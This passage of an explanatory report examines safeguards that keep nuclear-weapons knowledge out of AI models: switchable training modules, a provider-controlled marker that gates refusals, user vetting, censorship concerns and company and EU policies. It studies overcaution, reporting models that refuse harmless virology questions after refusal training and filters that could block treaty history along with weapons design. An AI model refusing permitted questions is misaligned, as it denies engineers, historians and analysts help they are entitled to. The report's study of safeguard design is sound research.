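2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

combinations from one training run. With ordinary filtering, every combination needs its own run, so the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared cost five times as much to train.

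Averaged over the subjects, switching modules off removed about as much knowledge as filtering did and left the model about as strong on the remaining subjects. When the researchers hid half the labels, switching modules off removed more than filtering did. The model could then predict text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for ordinary filtering. This is encouraging for nuclear text, since labels are hard to obtain.

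But the nuclear module covered nuclear physics in general. Switching it off for the public would take away much of what a physics student or reactor engineer needs, and a narrower module for weapons would require someone to separate weapons material from general nuclear physics in the training text. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

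In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose leaving dangerous knowledge in the model and controlling when the model uses it. They put a special marker before dangerous sentences in the training text, then taught the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The provider controls the marker and could presumably add it for vetted users. Typing the marker into a question didn't help users get an answer. The method only works for hosted models, because anyone with the parameters would also have the knowledge.

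### What vetting achieves when the documents are public

All these designs work best for information that people can't get elsewhere. A restricted library of public nuclear documents would mainly save its users the work of finding and selecting them. In the invented example, someone who can search would gain only 4 points from access to the fuller version.

Letting vetted users get help with the documents could be worth much more. Suppose the public gets a filtered version whose classifiers stop it from interpreting anything close to weapon design, while vetted users get the unfiltered version without those blocks. In the same example, the public would score about 40 and vetted users 70. Vetting would then be useful mostly because it lets a provider apply strict classifiers to everyone else without cutting off people with good reasons to ask.

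*ChemGuard-MS* (2026), a study of screening chemistry requests to language models, provides an example of vetting. Researchers who want its data state their institution and planned analysis, and someone reviews each request, with a target of 30 working days. Even successful applicants don't get the raw dangerous questions and answers.

A six-week wait is manageable for a university project, but too long for a journalist checking a claim before publication. A requirement to name an institution would also shut out people who have contributed a lot to the open nuclear record, such as Howard Morland, a freelance writer, and the two independent researchers who saved the Los Alamos reports.

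Checking institutional affiliations is least useful against a government, whose scientists may work at real research institutes and have publications and official letters to prove it. It should work better against individuals and small groups, though they are less likely to have nuclear material.

### Engineers, historians and arms control analysts

Reactor engineers are likely to lose the most from a broad filter, because their subject is the closest to weapons. The loss could affect safety, since a filter based on weapons vocabulary might remove the review of accidental chain reactions that Los Alamos withdrew after 2001.

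A historian may need less of the physics but depends on details found in unusual places. If a filter removes the technical passages from a memoir, the model may still summarise the political story well but leave out the reason a test failed. A historian who knows the field might notice the omission, but a student probably wouldn't.

Arms control analysts are the hardest users to accommodate. To judge whether a government's account of its nuclear programme is believable, an analyst may have to ask what its equipment could produce and what else it would need. Someone working for that government could ask almost the same questions, so a classifier strict enough to stop them would often stop the analyst too.

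The marker experiment gives some idea of how safeguards affect nearby subjects. The original model refused none of a set of harmless virology questions. It refused 48% of them after ordinary refusal training on dangerous biology and 30% with the marker method, which is better but would still frustrate virologists. Lee and colleagues also found that models that kept more of the dangerous knowledge were better at refusing only the dangerous questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs.

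That finding counts against filtering, and one of Rathi and Radford's results fits it. Their filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model filtered for nuclear weapons might similarly identify questions about nuclear weapons but be unable to distinguish those about treaty history from those about design. If its developer trained it to refuse the subject, it could refuse both kinds of question.

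A filtered model that doesn't refuse a question may answer it wrongly, which can be worse for an honest user than a refusal. A historian who gets a refusal at least knows to look in an archive. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but entirely false answers to medical questions, and a false yield or date could be just as hard to spot.

A filtered model with web search can read the documents left out of its training data, which weakens the safeguard but also reduces the harm to honest users. If it can read the accident review, it can help the reactor engineer, and if it can read the memoir, it can explain why the test failed. Filtering therefore does most of its harm to honest users who work offline, though an engineering firm can give its own copy of a model the documents it needs. Classifiers that block nuclear pages harm people who use hosted models, who have to wait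 for the provider to fix the classifier when it wrongly blocks a page.

### The same tools can serve censors

A government or company that can remove nuclear documents from a model's training data can remove other documents too. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety researchers are unintentionally building censorship tools, including data filtering. They cite reports that Chinese AI companies already use keyword lists to remove politically sensitive text. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Western models give somewhat censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because state control has shaped so much of the available text in it.

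Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop. They rate filtering as the hardest of the main methods to misuse because it requires control of the training process, a lot of computing power and considerable expertise. A hidden instruction or an output classifier is much easier to add. But filtering changes a model more deeply, and its effects are harder to reverse.

One reply is that censors don't need safety researchers' help. A government can ban foreign models outright, as China has done, and keyword lists are not new. This is a good answer to the claim that research on nuclear filters gives censors much new power, but it does less to address the worry about who decides what a filter removes.

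The National Nuclear Security Administration would be an obvious source of advice for a nuclear filter, because it has the experts. But as its redaction of the plutonium summary suggested, an agency could have reasons to want less training data about accidents, fallout or the case against a new weapons plant. Users can see a refusal and complain about it, but if reports of an accident were filtered out of the training data, the model would just seem poorly informed.

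Developers can therefore best answer the censorship objection by making their filtering open to inspection. A developer could publish the subjects it filters and the share of documents it removes. It could also test whether the model can still answer questions about the history of nuclear accidents, the health effects of nuclear tests and the arguments about weapons policy. A full list of removed documents would be too sensitive to publish, so an independent auditor would have to inspect it privately.

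Ball and Hackemann recommend similar measures, including audits and standard tests for suppressed information that work without the company's cooperation. They also want people to have a choice of competing models. Open-weight models help provide that choice, because a historian who distrusts one company's filter can use another model or add the missing documents. But a developer can't give historians this freedom without giving it to everyone else, which makes filtering a weak safeguard for open-weight models.

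### Current rules and company policies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure that may be appropriate, along with staged access to a model, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* also lists filtering and limits on access. The combined design includes both measures, though neither law firm's summary mentions a specific duty to filter nuclear text.

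Companies don't have to follow the code and can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. A developer that signs the code must keep systemic risks at an acceptable level but has considerable freedom in how it does so.

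Most large developers put nuclear weapons in a broad CBRN category. Amazon's framework covers all four kinds of weapon and sets its threshold at help that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy one. O'Brien and colleagues note that when Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration is better evidence than this statement that it takes nuclear risk seriously.

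Google's framework also has a CBRN category. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safeguards before a model reaches the framework's critical thresholds, and in April 2026 the company added a further set of tracked capability levels in some areas. Because a company could meet most of its commitments under such a broad category with biology tests, it is unclear from the category alone how much of the work concerns nuclear weapons.

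OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not include nuclear risk among its tracked categories, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover it. OpenAI (2026) announced the second framework in May, partly to meet the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. Even in that framework, OpenAI says that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

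The framework's three CBRN risk tiers reflect that priority. The middle tier covers help that lets novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the top tier's description and examples also focus on biology. The lowest tier is for models that offer little more than public information and search engines, or that give experts minor help. Its examples include finding scientific literature and combining public information within a field.

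A search-enabled model would do both of those things with nuclear literature. OpenAI's tier is reasonable if such help saves a user only an afternoon of library research. The tier would be too low if the model could also reconcile conflicting reports and identify what they left out. OpenAI's framework has no higher tier written for nuclear weapons.
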